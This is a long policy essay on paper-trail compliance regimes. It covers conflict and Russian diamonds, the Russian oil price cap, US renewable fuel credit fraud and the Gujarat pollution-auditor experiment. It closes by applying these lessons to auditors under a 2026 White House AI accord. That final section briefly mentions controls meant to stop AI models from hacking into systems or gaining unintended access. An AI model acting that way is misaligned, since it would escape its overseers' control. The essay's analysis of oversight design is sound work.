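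The Kimberley governments have still not fixed their definition of conflict diamonds. African producer countries proposed new wording in May 2025, but a meeting in Dubai that November ended without consensus, and civil society groups there said vetoes came from all sides. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the next annual meeting, in New Delhi, closed on 4 December 2026 without agreement despite the industry's appeal. The civil society groups said governments could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war in Ukraine.

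Private firms can move faster, because a buyer who wants a wider promise can ask for another sentence on the invoice. *When to Mention Warranties on an Invoice*, a guide for traders from the Belgian diamond industry's trade body, the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), lists the sentences in use. They include a statement that the diamonds do not come from Zimbabwe, another that rules out Marange by name, and a third that covers sanctions imposed by the US Treasury. Belgian law does not require any of them. AWDC warns traders that each one binds them by contract, and suggests that they ask their own supplier for the same promise.

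This is an advantage of a warranty chain over a treaty. But the warranty sentences about Zimbabwe and US sanctions begin with some version of "to the best of our knowledge", and a seller of polished stones from a mixed parcel may know little about where they came from.

### When governments wanted to know the origin

In December 2023 the G7 countries agreed to ban Russian diamonds, including those cut elsewhere. Russia was earning about €4 billion a year from diamonds, and the governments wanted to stop that money from funding its war. They now had to establish where a given stone came from, which the warranties had left to traders for twenty years. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) sets out the EU's measures, which came in stages.

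| From | What the EU banned or required |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | A ban on diamonds that come from Russia or pass through it |
| 1 March 2024 | The ban extends to Russian natural stones of 1 carat or more that a third country has processed |
| 1 September 2024 | The threshold falls to 0.5 carats, and the ban on stones processed elsewhere extends to synthetic diamonds |
| 1 March 2025 | Kimberley certificates for mixed parcels of rough must list every country of mining |
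| 1 January 2026 | Importers of polished stones of 0.5 carats or more must have evidence of origin |

The EU chose state verification for rough diamonds, and Belgium was a convenient place to do it because it handles 99.99 percent of the EU's rough imports. Every shipment with stones above the threshold must go through a single government office in Antwerp, the Diamond Office, unless it already has a certificate from there. Officials examine the papers and the stones, enter them in a registry and issue a "G7 certificate", a 35-digit number that goes on the import declaration.

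The Kimberley Process had never required certificates for mixed parcels to name the countries where the diamonds were mined. Under the rule of March 2025, the EU refuses most certificates that don't name them. Officials in Antwerp still rely on what the exporting government wrote, which is weaker evidence than a test but comes from a government rather than a chain of dealers. The EU got governments to name the countries of mining by refusing entry to parcels without that information.

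Polished diamonds were much harder. The European Commission's first guidance (2023) described the original plan, in which a shared digital ledger would query diamond-tracing systems and issue a certificate for each verified import. The ledger was meant to link certified rough stones to the polished stones cut from them, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025). If it had worked, it would have dealt with the mixing problem that Global Witness complained about.

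The EU meant to make this mandatory in September 2024. According to National Jeweler, it postponed the date twice, first to March 2025 and then to January 2026. Industry leaders had said that the rules were unclear and that firms weren't ready. In December 2025 the Commission conceded that countries still differed on what evidence to demand. The EU changed the law in April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) requires importers of polished diamonds to provide a due-diligence statement that the stones were not mined, processed or produced in Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the change requires statements "instead of certificates".

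After more than two years of work on a tracing system, the governments returned to relying on a signed declaration. The importer declares that the stones are not Russian and that it took "reasonable steps" to verify this and to keep stones of unknown origin apart from traceable ones. AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) call this an obligation of effort, not of result, so an importer who made proper inquiries but was deceived has met it. Ine Tassignon, AWDC's spokesperson, told JCK that the statement is "a self-declaration", but that importers must be able to back it up. Their evidence can include an attestation from the company that sold them the stones, and Tassignon advised traders to keep the email that proves they asked.

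Antwerp traders can also get the promise on the invoice. AWDC's list of warranties includes a statement that the diamonds were not mined or made in Russia, whether or not they were later transformed elsewhere, and AWDC advises importers to request it from suppliers. With that warranty, the measures against Russian diamonds closely resemble the System of Warranties for polished stones, except that the warranty names a country.

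The EU added an official who can ask for an importer's documents. Belgium's economy ministry has made random checks on shipments of polished diamonds since 4 May 2026, before the goods clear customs, according to AWDC's *Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds* (2026). If the papers are incomplete, the shipment may be blocked until the missing ones arrive. A blocked shipment affects a dealer immediately, and no one has to prove that a stone is Russian. This gives dealers a good reason to collect evidence, which the old system never really did.

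The evidence can still mislead an honest official. Suppose a factory in India imports 10,000 carats of rough from Botswana under one Kimberley certificate. If 40 percent of the weight survives cutting, the factory can make 4,000 carats of polished stones from it. But it sells 4,000 carats each to importers in Antwerp, New York and Tokyo, and sends each buyer a copy of the same certificate. Two thirds of those diamonds came from somewhere else. The official in Antwerp sees only one shipment and one certificate, and the weights are consistent. The only evidence on AWDC's list that could reveal the other two sales is records from a tracing platform, which are optional. An auditor could find the fraud by reconciling the factory's books, but the EU rules don't require anyone to audit the factory.

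The measures also exempt many diamonds. Stones under half a carat are exempt from the ban if a third country processed them. Jewellery made in third countries with Russian diamonds was also exempt as of December 2025, because the EU had postponed that part of the ban without setting a new date. Stocks that were outside Russia before the bans are exempt too. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that in August 2026 the US extended a similar exemption for another year, to 1 September 2027. An importer who claims the exemption has to show when the stones left Russia, which again depends on old paperwork.

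The EU has also acted directly against sellers. Its 21st sanctions package, in July 2026, targets major actors in Russia's diamond sector, according to *Brick by brick, the EU is dismantling Russia's war economy*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. On 30 November 2026, Russia's finance ministry said that the G7 had failed to set up its own checks of origin and that Russia was too large a producer for such checks to work, according to RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026). The ministry is not a neutral judge, and it is wrong about the EU's checks on rough diamonds, which have an office, a registry and certificates, but it is partly right about polished diamonds.

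### The case for the scheme

Defenders of the scheme think critics fault it for not doing things it was never meant to do. Bin Sulayem argues that governments created the Kimberley Process to stop diamonds from financing rebels and that it did so. He says conflict diamonds made up 4 to 15 percent of the world market before the scheme and make up less than 1 percent now. On this view, the exclusion of state violence is a limit of the scheme's mandate, which governments could change, rather than a design flaw. Decisions by consensus are slow, but 86 countries would not have accepted anything else. He adds that the scheme acts when its rules apply, and cites its embargo on the Central African Republic.

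A better argument for the warranties in particular is that they can reduce rebels' income even if nobody is ever caught signing falsely. Suppose a rough stone is worth $300 to a dealer who can sell it with a warranty. A rebel group has to find a dealer who will sign falsely, and that dealer wants $100 for the risk to his business, so the rebels get $200. They get less if enough dealers refuse altogether. On this view, we should look for a lower price for conflict diamonds, and we can learn little from a lack of expulsions.

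In 2004, when the diamond wars had died down and jewellers were losing interest, Runci also compared the warranties to insurance, which a firm resents paying for in quiet years but is glad to have when something goes wrong. The Russian ban gives this argument some support. When governments suddenly cared about a new kind of origin, Antwerp traders were already used to asking suppliers for written promises and keeping them on file, so AWDC only had to supply a new sentence for those promises.

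The fall in conflict diamonds is the weakest part of the defence, though people quote it most. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, the year before the Kimberley Process took effect, so the trade in their diamonds would have shrunk anyway. The highest estimate of the starting figure is nearly four times the lowest. The count also uses the Kimberley definition, which leaves out the Marange diamonds. Nobody seems to have a way to tell how much of any remaining effect came from the governments' certificates and how much from the industry's warranties.

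The argument about prices could be right, but Bin Sulayem offers no evidence that conflict diamonds sell at a discount because of the warranties. Runci's insurance argument holds up best, because it requires only that the habit of writing and keeping warranties be useful later, as it was in 2024. But the EU did not rely on that habit alone. It required rough diamonds to go through a government office before reaching the market, and although it accepted traders' signatures for polished diamonds, it kept the power to stop shipments.

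## Two paper trails required by law: Russian oil and US renewable fuel

A diamond dealer who passes on a false warranty in good faith seldom loses money as a result. In two other trades, the law requires written statements, and governments had to decide who pays when one is false. A shipowner or insurer that relies in good faith on a false statement about the price of Russian oil is not punished, but a US refiner that buys a false renewable fuel credit in good faith usually has to buy a replacement.

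### A price that most firms never see

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their firms from shipping, insuring or financing Russian crude oil bound for other countries if the buyer paid more than a set price. They extended the rule to refined products in February 2023. These governments had banned Russian oil from their own markets but wanted it to keep reaching other countries, at a price that left Russia less money for its war in Ukraine. EU members agreed on $60 a barrel for crude, according to Morrison Foerster's *Coalition Powers Impose Russian Oil Price Cap and Outline Implementation*.

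The cap could affect a sale from Russia to India because many of the firms that insure and finance such shipments are in the countries that imposed it. But no official in Washington or London routinely sees the contract for that sale. The US Treasury therefore had private companies enforce the cap, as Energy Connects' *US Treasury Releases Guidance on Russian Oil-Price Cap Plan* reported. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), sorted these companies into three tiers by how much they normally know about the price.

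| Tier | Typical firms | Access to the price | What the firm must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders, commodity brokers | Regular | Invoices, contracts or proof of payment |
| 2 | Banks, ship agents, customs brokers | Sometimes, on request | Price documents where practicable, otherwise the customer's signed affirmation |
| 3 | Insurers, shipowners, flag registries | Not in the ordinary course of business | The customer's signed affirmation |

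In the affirmation, which the rules call an attestation, the customer commits to a price at or below the cap. Every firm must keep its papers for five years.

A price is easier to affirm than a chip's future use, because the buyer and seller both know the price when they sign. But they also have the most reason to hide it, and everyone else's paperwork depends on what they write.

### Protection for the honest insurer

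A government can penalise a firm for breaking sanctions even if the firm did not know it was doing so. In Britain the penalty can reach £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, according to the *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*, updated in July 2025 by OFSI, the Treasury's sanctions office. A shipowner who could owe that much because a customer lied might well refuse to carry any Russian oil, but the governments wanted the oil to keep moving.

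They solved this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it relied in good faith on another firm's affirmation. OFAC promises not to hold an insurer liable for a customer's lie if the insurer reasonably relied on the affirmation and kept it. OFSI makes a slightly weaker promise. It "does not anticipate" acting against a firm that completed the paperwork and did appropriate due diligence, and would instead pursue whoever falsified the affirmation.

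Much therefore depends on what counts as due diligence. OFAC expects the checks that are customary in a firm's industry, and OFSI prescribes no specific measures. Both treat a customer's reluctance to supply price information as a warning sign. OFSI also asks what an honest and reasonable person would have suspected from the facts, so an insurer can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

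Still, suppose an insurer earns $50,000 from covering a voyage and could spend $5,000 on investigating the price. The customer has lied about the price, but the insurer has no reason to suspect it. If the insurer doesn't investigate, it keeps the $50,000 and pays no penalty. If it investigates and finds the lie, it has spent $5,000 and must give up the $50,000. An insurer may care about its reputation, or about the war, but the safe harbour gives it no financial reason to look harder than the rules require.

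### From one promise a year to one for each voyage

At first an insurer could collect the affirmation when a customer renewed its annual policy, or write a clause into the policy that excluded oil sold above the cap. One signature could then cover a dozen voyages before anyone had arranged them or agreed on prices. This gave up the main advantage of affirming a price, because the customer was again making a promise about the future.

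In December 2023 the US revised its guidance to require firms that wanted the safe harbour to receive an affirmation each time a ship loaded Russian oil, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024). Mondaq's *The US Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC)* reports that firms had until 19 February 2024 to comply. The British rules also require an affirmation for each voyage, and a trip counts as two voyages if one tanker transfers its oil to another at sea.

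The new affirmations can arrive after the tanker has delivered its cargo, because OFSI gives traders with contracts covering several voyages up to 30 days after each loading to send them to the shipowner and the main insurers. Even when an insurer discovers a lie during the voyage, OFSI does not consider it reasonable to cancel the cover immediately. A tanker that loaded in Russia continues to its destination, and the insurer withdraws in port. This is sensible because it avoids leaving an uninsured tanker at sea, but the discovery will usually come too late to stop the cargo.

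The revision also dealt with a way to evade the cap without falsifying the oil price. The cap covers the oil but not the cost of shipping and insuring it. Suppose a cargo is worth $72 a barrel at the port, and carrying it to the buyer costs $6 a barrel. The seller invoices $60 for the oil and $18 for transport, which it arranges through a shipping company it secretly owns. The buyer pays $78 a barrel, which is what the oil and transport are worth, and every affirmation accurately gives the invoiced oil price of $60. The seller has collected $12 a barrel above the cap, or $8.4 million on a cargo of 700,000 barrels.

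Finkelstein, on the legal site JD Supra, explains that sellers had used such opaque costs to conceal oil priced above the cap. Firms with access to the individual costs must now itemise them on request for others in the chain, so a bank can compare the freight bill with market rates. This comparison works best when market rates are stable. *UK Tightens Russian Oil Sanctions as U.S. Weighs Relief* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they were at record highs in October 2026, and rates that high make an inflated bill harder to spot.

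A seller can also avoid the cap by pretending that the oil is not Russian. The British government's *Oil Price Cap (OPC) advisory* warns that traders do this with forged certificates of origin, sometimes together with false affirmations. OFAC lets firms rely on a certificate of origin unless they have reason to doubt it, so a good forgery can deceive an honest insurer as easily as a false invoice can.

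Once a refinery outside Russia has turned the crude into diesel, the cap no longer applies to it, just as the rules for rough diamonds no longer apply to a stone once it is cut. In October 2026, refineries in India, Türkiye and Brunei that use Russian crude exported €1.6 billion of oil products to countries with sanctions on Russia, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), a study from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air.

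### What the tanker figures can show

Researchers can track tankers much more easily than prices. Wickenden reports that tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. The "shadow fleet", ships that carry Russian oil without Western owners or insurers, carried the rest. Shadow tankers under sanctions carried 60 percent of the total, and those not under sanctions carried the remaining few percent.

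So Western shipowners and insurers could have helped to sell at most 37 percent of that month's oil at prices above the cap. The true share could be as low as zero, because outsiders cannot tell whether a cargo's paperwork is accurate. The safe harbour hardly matters for the 60 percent on the sanctioned tankers, since exporters had found ships that did not need it.

Wickenden also estimates that a much lower cap of $30 a barrel, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by a quarter that month, or €3.4 billion, "if fully enforced". This estimate combines the effects of a lower cap and perfect enforcement, so we can't use it to work out how much Russia gained from false affirmations under the existing cap.

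The temptation to lie may have grown. Oil prices rose in 2026 after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the EU then proposed to freeze its cap, which would otherwise have risen with the market (Verhelst 2026, *EU proposes freezing Russian oil price cap to stop Kremlin war chest*). If a cargo of 700,000 barrels could fetch $80 a barrel, a seller who obeys the $44 cap gives up about $25 million, three times what the seller in the freight example gained by cheating.

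Recent enforcement has concentrated on ships, ports and companies. Britain has put more than 600 shadow-fleet oil tankers under sanctions, Schuler reports, and its marines boarded one of them, the Smyrtos, in the English Channel. In April 2026 the EU listed an oil terminal in Indonesia for its links to the shadow fleet and evasion of the cap (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). In November it imposed sanctions on the fleet's owners, managers and insurers (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026). A government can watch where a tanker goes, but to prove that an affirmation was false it needs the real price, which may appear only in the files of a Russian exporter and a foreign buyer.

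### A cap that no longer binds everyone

The countries behind the cap have also applied it differently. In March 2026 the US issued a licence that temporarily paused its cap, while the EU and British caps still applied, according to Reed Smith's *Temporary US sanctions relief for Russian seaborne oil products*. gCaptain's *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver Through June as Oil Markets Tighten* (2026) reports that a later version covered oil loaded by 17 April and ran until 17 June. During the pause, insurers in London still needed affirmations that their competitors in New York did not.

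The EU, by contrast, froze its crude cap in July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* puts the cap at $44 a barrel, while Primorske novice's *Ocene EU* (2026) puts it at $44.70 and reports that the freeze lasts 12 months. EU officials estimated that the freeze would deprive Russia of €3.5 billion over that period. Britain also still maintains its price cap licences. On 1 October it extended an exemption for Sakhalin-2, an energy project in Russia's far east, to the end of the year, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 1, 2026* (2026).

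The EU has also taken steps to abandon the price affirmations. Its April package prepared a full ban on services for tankers carrying Russian oil, which would replace the price cap, but Euronews (2026) reported that governments had put the ban on hold until the G7 agreed. It was still on hold in August, according to Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026). Under a full ban, an insurer would need to know only whether the oil was Russian, not what anyone paid for it. That would be simpler to establish, although the insurer may still be relying on a forged certificate.

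### A number for every batch of fuel

In the US market for renewable fuel, the claim that could be false is that the fuel exists. US law requires the country to use set volumes of renewable fuel, such as ethanol and biodiesel, each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converts these volumes into percentages that each refiner or importer of petrol and diesel must meet.

Refiners prove they have done so with Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. As EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) explains, a producer or importer assigns these numbers to every batch of renewable fuel. A refiner can buy RINs with the fuel or separately. Transfer documents accompany the sale, and traders report their transactions to the EPA's electronic system.

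A RIN is in effect the producer's affirmation that it made a certain amount of qualifying fuel. A refiner that buys only the RINs never sees the fuel. Between about 2010 and 2013, several sellers exploited this by issuing RINs for fuel they had never made. A transaction system can track a RIN from owner to owner, but it can't show that the fuel was ever made. The books of a trader who resells fake RINs balance, just as the Antwerp dealer's did.

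### Why honest buyers had to pay

The EPA calls its liability rule "buyer beware". Anyone who transfers or uses an invalid RIN is liable, and a refiner can't count one towards its quota. If the producer fails to replace the RIN, the refiner has to buy a valid one, so it can pay twice for the same gallon and face a penalty as well.

Refiners thought this unfair. In December 2013 their trade association asked the EPA to end the duty to replace older invalid RINs, according to the agency's reply (EPA, 2014). In comments on the agency's proposed rule, refiners also argued that they should never have to make up for someone else's fraud.

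The EPA rejected this argument in its final rule. Congress had required certain volumes of real fuel. If each RIN stood for one gallon and refiners were allowed to count 10 million fake ones, the country would use 10 million fewer gallons than the law required. The agency also wanted refiners to have a reason to check. A refiner that might have to pay twice would look more closely at the producer, or at whoever vouched for it.

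Refiners did not always bear the loss. Buyers of invalid RINs sued the traders who had sold them, according to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Renewable Identification Number Quality Assurance Program* (2014). A refiner with a fake RIN has an actual loss to recover, unlike a jeweller with a conflict diamond.

After the frauds, some refiners began sending their own auditors to the plants, and some bought only from producers they trusted. Small producers suffered most, because a visit costs about the same at any plant. Suppose a visit costs $20,000 and a RIN costs $1. The visit adds 0.04 cents to the cost of each RIN if the producer sells 50 million a year, but 4 cents if it sells 500,000. If the refiner thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the small producer is a fraud, its expected loss from buying all 500,000 RINs without a check is $10,000, half the cost of the visit. The refiner could skip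 the visit and take that risk, but buying from the large producer is simpler.

This is roughly what the EPA observed. Refiners valued some RINs more than others, small producers had difficulty selling theirs, and trading became harder across the market. Honest small producers therefore bore part of the cost of other people's fraud, although the rule did not make them liable for it.

### The audit programme of 2014

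The EPA responded with a voluntary programme in which an independent auditor checks a producer on behalf of all its potential buyers. Refiners that buy from the same plant no longer each need to send their own auditor.

The auditor verifies the raw materials, checks that the plant received enough of them to make the fuel it reports, and compares the fuel with the RINs. This is reconciliation that starts from a physical quantity. If a plant claims 10 million gallons of biodiesel but bought only enough vegetable oil for 2 million, the auditor finds a problem that comparing RIN sales would not reveal. The programme also requires site visits.

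A refiner that buys verified RINs gets a defence against civil penalties if they later prove invalid. It has to show that six conditions probably held:

- An auditor verified the RINs under a plan that the EPA had approved.
- The refiner neither knew nor had reason to know that they were invalid when it used or sold them.
- The refiner or the auditor told the EPA within five business days of finding out.
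- The refiner did not cause the problem.
- It had no financial interest in the producer.
- It corrected its records and its compliance figures.

(The second and sixth conditions don't apply if the producer has replaced the RINs.) The producer that issued the invalid RINs can't use the defence, and neither can a buyer of unverified RINs, however honest it was. The main difference from the oil rules is that the fuel defence requires an outsider to have examined the plant, whereas an insurer of oil shipments can be protected by a customer's signature and ordinary due diligence.

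Even then, the defence only removes the penalty, and the refiner still has to replace the RINs if the producer does not. For 2014 to 2016, the EPA exempted up to 2 percent of a refiner's quota from this requirement. If a refiner needs 10 million RINs and finds that 500,000 of its verified ones are fake, after the producer has gone bankrupt, the exemption covers 200,000. The refiner has to replace the other 300,000, which costs $300,000 at $1 each. Without verification, it would have had to replace all 500,000 and could also have faced a penalty.

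The EPA had first offered a stronger alternative, in which the auditor had to replace the fake RINs. The auditor's liability was capped at 2 percent of the RINs it had verified under this option in that year and the previous four, but it had to be able to pay at any time. An auditor that had verified 100 million RINs over those five years would need the means to replace 2 million. This option also required continuous monitoring of the plants, whereas the cheaper one relied on quarterly checks.

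Hardly anyone wanted this guarantee at its price. Four auditors signed up informally to provide it, but only one used it, and it accounted for less than a fifth of the nearly 480 million RINs that auditors had verified or were verifying by February 2014. Small producers, whom the EPA had hoped to help, feared they couldn't afford it. The agency dropped the option for RINs issued after 2014.

That left refiners to watch the auditors, since refiners would pay for an auditor's mistakes. The EPA also requires auditors to be independent and approves their plans, but independence is harder to secure if the producer pays them. The EPA expected the programme to help small producers sell their RINs and to reduce the number of invalid ones, but these were predictions, and the EPA had designed the programme itself.

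### Does it matter who pays?

The fuel market offers some evidence that buyers check more carefully when a false statement costs them money. Refiners were sending auditors to plants before the EPA finished its programme. In the oil trade, governments had to order the change from yearly affirmations to one for each voyage. Firms that followed the old rules had been just as safe from penalties.

But refiners were already liable during the frauds. The threat of paying twice did not make them inspect the plants until several frauds had come to light, so liability alone was not enough. They may have underestimated the risk, or each may have assumed that another buyer had checked the plants. The EPA's enforcement, the lawsuits and the refiners' own audits also came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to credit any later improvement to the liability rule alone.

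The markets also differ in what a careful buyer or insurer can find out. A refiner's auditor can visit a biodiesel plant, look at the tanks and ask for the receipts for vegetable oil. A London insurer has no such access to a Russian exporter or to the trader that bought its oil. Making the insurer pay for false affirmations would give it a stronger reason to check the price but would do little to help it check. It might instead charge more or stop covering Russian cargoes.

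It is also easier to repair the damage from a false RIN. The refiner buys a valid one, and the country gets the renewable fuel that Congress required. Nobody can reverse an oil sale after Russia has spent the money. A government could make the insurer pay the amount above the cap, but in the freight example that would be $8.4 million for a voyage on which the insurer earned $50,000. (A liability rule for compute would face the same difficulty, because nobody can replace a finished training run with a permitted one.)

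Finally, a refiner can't leave the RIN market as long as it sells petrol or diesel in the US. It can avoid small producers, as some did, but it still has to get RINs from somebody. A Russian exporter that can't get Western insurance can use the shadow fleet instead. Exporters did this on a large scale even though the safe harbour made it fairly easy for Western firms to keep working with them. A stricter rule might have made the remaining affirmations more reliable, but it would probably have applied to less of the oil.

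## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat and its bearing on AI audits

A refiner that buys verified fuel credits relies on an auditor who may be paid by the fuel producer. Similarly, the accountant who counts an Antwerp dealer's carats may be paid by the dealer. Either could lose a client by finding a problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this conflict of interest matters in a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

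### Readings just below the limit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's boiler chimney and wastewater, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

Nobody involved trusted the audit reports, although the system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator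 did not follow them up.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who did all the work for the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees. Presumably many auditors skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures.

To learn what the plants emitted, Duflo and colleagues sent technical staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded it, but in the repeat measurements 59 percent did. The auditors also placed 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with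 19 percent in the repeat measurements.

A cluster like this does not prove that anyone lied. Factories might have spent only enough on filters to get just below the limit, or officials might have set the limit where most factories already were. But in both cases the repeat measurements would have clustered there too, and they did not. The auditors even reported some very clean plants as just below the limit, probably because making up a figure was cheaper than taking a sample.

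### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 233 chosen at random came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. The college staff then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work.

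The auditors knew how likely a repeat visit was. If each audit had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who made up the results of ten audits would have only about a one-in-nine chance of getting no repeat visits.

In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy, which they judged by how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

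### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, about 56 percent of the repeat readings across all pollutants were within the legal limits, but the auditors reported a share of about 85 percent. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules that year. These firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement came from the same firms reporting more honestly, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

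Some false reporting continued. At the plants under the new rules, auditors reported 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, but only 14 percent of the repeat readings fell there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

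The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. A warranty chain would have the same weakness if nobody acted on what its auditors found.

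### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so a government can't learn from the experiment which of them it could leave out. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that a repeat visit made audit firms more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checks.

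Higher pay alone was probably not enough. A firm that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting, but still reported fewer violations at the plants that had hired it. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when an audit was reasonably likely.

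The researchers argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip the laboratory work if the fee did not cover it. This economic argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

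The arrangement might also be hard to keep up. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the college staff might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, whereas a permanent scheme would have to collect it, most likely from the plants. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though they describe these figures as far from definitive.

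The new rules did not fix the problem of missing reports either. About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file.

### Letting the buyer pay

A company that issues bonds often pays a credit rating agency to rate them, but some agencies charge investors instead. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the issuer seemed to have more business at stake. This is consistent with the Gujarat result, though the study was not an experiment.

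Refiners made a similar switch when they sent their own auditors to biofuel plants, because those auditors had a client who wanted them to find problems. A warranty chain could use the same arrangement without a central fund, but only if the buyer loses something when an affirmation is false, which seldom happens in the diamond trade.

Reputation might also keep auditors honest. An audit firm with a large market share has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that in the United States, even very concentrated audit markets have not kept reports reliable without a regulator watching.

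### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now listed under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The accord covers how AI models behave rather than who holds the chips, but it will create a group of auditors with some access to the companies that train the largest models.

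*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. The company runs safety controls on its models. An internal team checks that they work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

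Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

So each company selects its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Mascellino mentions no right for the auditor to see particular models, training records or test results. Unless someone adds such a right, access will depend on the contract between the auditor and the company.

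| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the company |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody, under the commitments so far |
| Who sets the standard | The government | The government | The company |
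| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The minimum standards must cover the accord's controls. These should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. They should also address risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. Each company must also publish a roadmap for its controls by 31 December, covering cybersecurity and biosecurity among other areas, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

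The deadlines come in an awkward order, because a company can choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. The company also writes those standards itself, whereas a Gujarat plant could choose a lenient auditor but could not change the limit of 150 milligrams. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which would help if those standards are stricter than each would have written alone.

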